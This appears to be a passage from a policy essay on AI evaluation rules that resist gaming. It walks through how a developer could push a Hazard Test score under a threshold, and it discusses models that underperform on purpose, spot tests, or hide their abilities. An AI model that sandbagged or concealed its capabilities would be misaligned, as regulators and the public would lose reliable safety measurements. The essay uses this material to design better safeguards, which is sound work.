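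In AI safety, the unmeasured task is looking for dangers nobody has listed. If a threshold makes one point worth $40 million, a company will put its best safety researchers on the listed dangers instead. A regulator can't remove this pressure as the homeowner can, because customers will still pay for the model. But it can apply another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results by giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. The developer could work on its scores while an outside team with no stake in them looks for new dangers.

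### Keeping the developer guessing

The regulator can also make each point more expensive to remove. Suppose it has five equally good sets of test questions and picks one at random after the developer submits its system. The developer pays 2 to remove one point from one set, but the regulator has only a 20% chance of picking that set, so the preparation is worth 2. Preparing for all five sets costs 10 per point. Either way, the gap falls from five points to one.

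This depends on the tricks for one set not working on another. If the developer can train the system to recognise tests in general, it needs to do so only once, and the gap returns to five points. A developer can also get around the repair by resubmitting. If it prepares for one set and submits five times, it has a 67% chance of being given that set at least once.

The idea dates back to at least 1830, when Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't tell what the examiners would ask. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when it is worth keeping rewards unpredictable. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer announces fixed rewards, the worker concentrates too much on the easier task. If the employer instead commits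 to choosing at random which task to reward more, a worker who dislikes risk does some of both as insurance.

The uncertainty makes the job less attractive, so the employer has to pay more. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open scheme is better if the worker has no private information or isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer has little need for the worker to balance the two tasks. They consider only schemes in which, after the employer's random choice, pay rises in proportion to each result.

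A safety regulator's situation meets two of these conditions fairly well. A developer usually knows better than the regulator which scores it can easily lower, and a system that is safe with chemistry but dangerous with viruses is not much use. It is less clear whether a large company dislikes risk enough, but the test with five sets of questions doesn't depend on this, because preparing for one set is a bad bet even for a developer willing to take risks.

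The regulator should publish the test's rules, including the hazards, the scoring and the thresholds. Hardt and colleagues point out that information leaks and that outsiders can often infer a hidden rule from the decisions it produces. The regulator should hide only the questions, which it can replace.

### A one-line rule and how to pass it

A legislature in a hurry might enact this:

> A developer may release any AI model that scores 20 or less on the Hazard Test.

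Suppose the Hazard Test averages a model's scores for four dangers, and a developer has a model that would average 30 if tested thoroughly with the tools its customers will use. The developer can make the model pass in three steps.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Evading oversight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough test | 44 | 24 | 36 | 16 | 30 |
| After training on the style of the test questions | 44 | 8 | 36 | 4 | 23 |
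| Without customers' tools | 44 | 8 | 28 | 4 | 21 |
| Lowest of several runs on an early version | 42 | 7 | 24 | 3 | 19 |

The first step exploits the measure, because the test averages the four dangers and the developer can work on the two that are easiest to improve while doing nothing about biological weapons. The second exploits the scope, since the rule covers a "model" and doesn't mention the search engine and code interpreter that come with it. The last exploits the timing, because the rule doesn't specify which version to test or how many attempts are allowed.

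The score has dropped by 11 points. At 2 a point, that drop would cost 22, which is more than the release is worth, but leaving out the tools costs nothing and repeating a test costs very little. Loose wording makes gaming easy, so most of the redrafting is meant to make it harder.

### Rewriting the measure

The new rule scores each danger separately and uses only the highest score. The invented model now scores 44, however well it does on the other three dangers. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which a good result on one requirement can't make up for a bad result on another. It also requires evidence, such as logs, for every score.

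An evaluator appointed by the regulator chooses the questions, tools and computing budget, and removes the model's refusals before testing. Under this clause, the developer cannot choose how its model is measured, whereas employers could test either contributions or projected pensions (see "Changing the measure").

A model may still underperform on purpose. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists signs of this, such as correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, uneven results on equally hard tasks, and lower scores in tests than in real work. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats evaluation as a game between the evaluator and a possibly misaligned AI. In a well-designed test, the AI can't tell whether it is being tested or used. The evaluator should therefore build some tasks from real customer requests, with private details removed.

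Finally, the rule uses the upper end of the evaluator's margin of error, so a developer that makes its results erratic raises its own score instead of getting more chances at a lucky low score.

### Rewriting the scope

The new rule covers a "system", meaning everything a customer can reach through the product. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that companies respond to risk-based rules by moving functions to other organisations or countries, pushing risk onto users, or switching to similar but less visible practices. The definition therefore includes tools and models supplied by other companies. As with the employees described under "Deciding who and what is counted", the developer should not be able to improve the result by choosing what to leave out.

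Separate scores create a problem of their own if a product sends requests to more than one model.

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 6 |
| Model B | 6 | 30 |
| Product that picks A or B at random | 18 | 18 |

Each model fails a limit of 20, but the product passes on both dangers. The product still isn't safe, because someone who sends a question about biological weapons twice has a 75% chance of reaching model A at least once.

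In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove that this weakness is general. For a rule to deter every provider that breaks a requirement while keeping every provider that meets it, the main condition is that any random mixture of failing systems must also fail. A checklist of separate limits usually breaks this condition, even if each limit would work alone. They assume that the regulator sees only a system's outputs and that providers enter the market if they expect to profit.

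A regulator in that position can ban all such mixtures, but it will reject some providers that comply. A better rule would require the developer to list every model that can answer a request, and the evaluator to test each one separately.

### Rewriting the timing

The evaluator tests the version the developer intends to release, on dates the evaluator chooses. Employers had to use a representative day for the coverage test for the same reason (see "Deciding when and under what conditions to measure"). The developer must register each submission beforehand and wait 60 days after a failure, which discourages it from retrying until a familiar set of questions comes up.

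Testing continues after release, even once a system has passed several times. The reason comes from a theoretical result. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an examiner who tests someone repeatedly during a probation period, when a bad candidate can spend resources to imitate a good one. In the model, an examiner who can commit to a plan in advance keeps the test the same throughout, even when nearly certain which kind of candidate it is. The need to deter imitation also limits how intensively the examiner can test. The new rule therefore sets a testing schedule in law instead of letting the regulator test less as it grows more confident. The model assumes that the candidate's type never changes, but AI products change often, so the rule adds a new test after any significant update.

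### Adding minimums, a slope and a purpose rule

The last clauses depend less on an accurate score. Every system gets some safeguards, additional safeguards increase with each point between 15 and 25, and the regulator can set aside a result that a developer obtained by manipulation. The section "Required minimums and rules about purpose" gives the pension precedents for all three.

The purpose clause also lets the regulator reject a result that the model distorted on its own, but the regulator can penalise the developer only if the developer caused the distortion or knew about it. The regulator aims to catch half of all manipulation and impose a loss of 16. The expected penalty is still 8, but mistakes do less harm.

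### The final text

> 1. An evaluator appointed by the regulator scores each system separately for every hazard in Schedule A. The system's score is the highest of these, taken at the upper end of the evaluator's margin of error.
>
> 2. The evaluator draws tasks at random from a pool that the developer has not seen, uses the tools and computing budget in Schedule B, and removes the system's refusals before testing.
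>
> 3. A system includes every model that can answer a customer's request, and all tools and memory available to those models, whoever supplies them. The developer must list these models, and the evaluator must test each separately.
>
> 4. The evaluator tests the version that the developer intends to release, on dates of the evaluator's choosing. The developer must register every submission in advance and may not resubmit within 60 days of a failure.
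>
> 5. The evaluator repeats the test every three months, and whenever the combined changes since the last full test are significant.
>
> 6. Every system must have the safeguards in Schedule C, whatever its score. If the score is between 15 and 25, the developer must add the safeguards in Schedule D, which increase with each point. A developer may not release a system that scores 25 or more.
>
> 7. The regulator may reject any result that understates a system's risk. If the developer caused the understatement without making the system safer, or knew of it and did not report it, the developer is liable for a penalty. A developer may ask for a ruling before it acts.
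>
> 8. Clauses 1 to 7 also apply to a system that the developer uses extensively inside the company, as if the developer were releasing it.

### Remaining weaknesses and costs

Nobody knows the true values of the model's numbers. A regulator might estimate what a release is worth from a company's revenue, but the cost of removing a point is much harder to find out, because developers have no reason to disclose their cheapest tricks. The regulator could pay outside researchers to lower a system's score without making it safer, and record what they spend. That would give an upper limit on the developer's cost, because the developer knows its own system better.

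The rule is also weaker against the most valuable systems. Suppose release is worth 30 to one developer, while the safeguards required just below a score of 25 cost 10. Getting under 25 is worth 20. With an expected penalty of 8, it is worth faking a reduction of up to six points, so a system with a true risk of 31 can get through. Safeguards that cost a share of revenue would help. If they took a tenth of the release's value for each point above 15, the riskiest system to get through would have a true risk of 26. But developers whose systems have true risks above 23 would find it worth faking their scores down to 15 to avoid the extra safeguards.

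The worst case is a model that hides its abilities without the developer's direction. The developer spends nothing on the concealment and faces no penalty if it doesn't know about it, so the gap has no limit. Clause 7 helps only if somebody notices the concealment, and until then only the minimum safeguards in Schedule C protect the public.

Schedule A covers only known hazards. The regulator could reserve part of every evaluation for an open-ended search for others, but it would have to decide what to do with a finding that has no score. The definition of a system also leaves out combinations of different companies' products, and a user can combine two products that each pass to do something neither can do alone.

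Safe developers will face extra costs when their scores are too high. If each of the four hazards has an independent 5% chance of a score that is seriously too high, a system has about a 19% chance of at least one such error, and one is enough to raise the result because the rule counts the highest score. Using the upper end of the margin of error raises these costs further. But under the slope, a two-point error adds only 2 to the cost of safeguards.

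Testing is expensive too. A product with three models needs 12 assessments each time, or 48 a year. At $200,000 each, they cost $9.6 million, nearly a quarter of the release's modeled value of $40 million. Testing a product with one model would cost a third as much, so the rule gives developers a reason to build simpler products. It would also discourage small companies from entering the market unless the regulator paid for some of the testing or applied the full rule only to the most capable systems. A capability threshold would need the same protection against gaming as the test.
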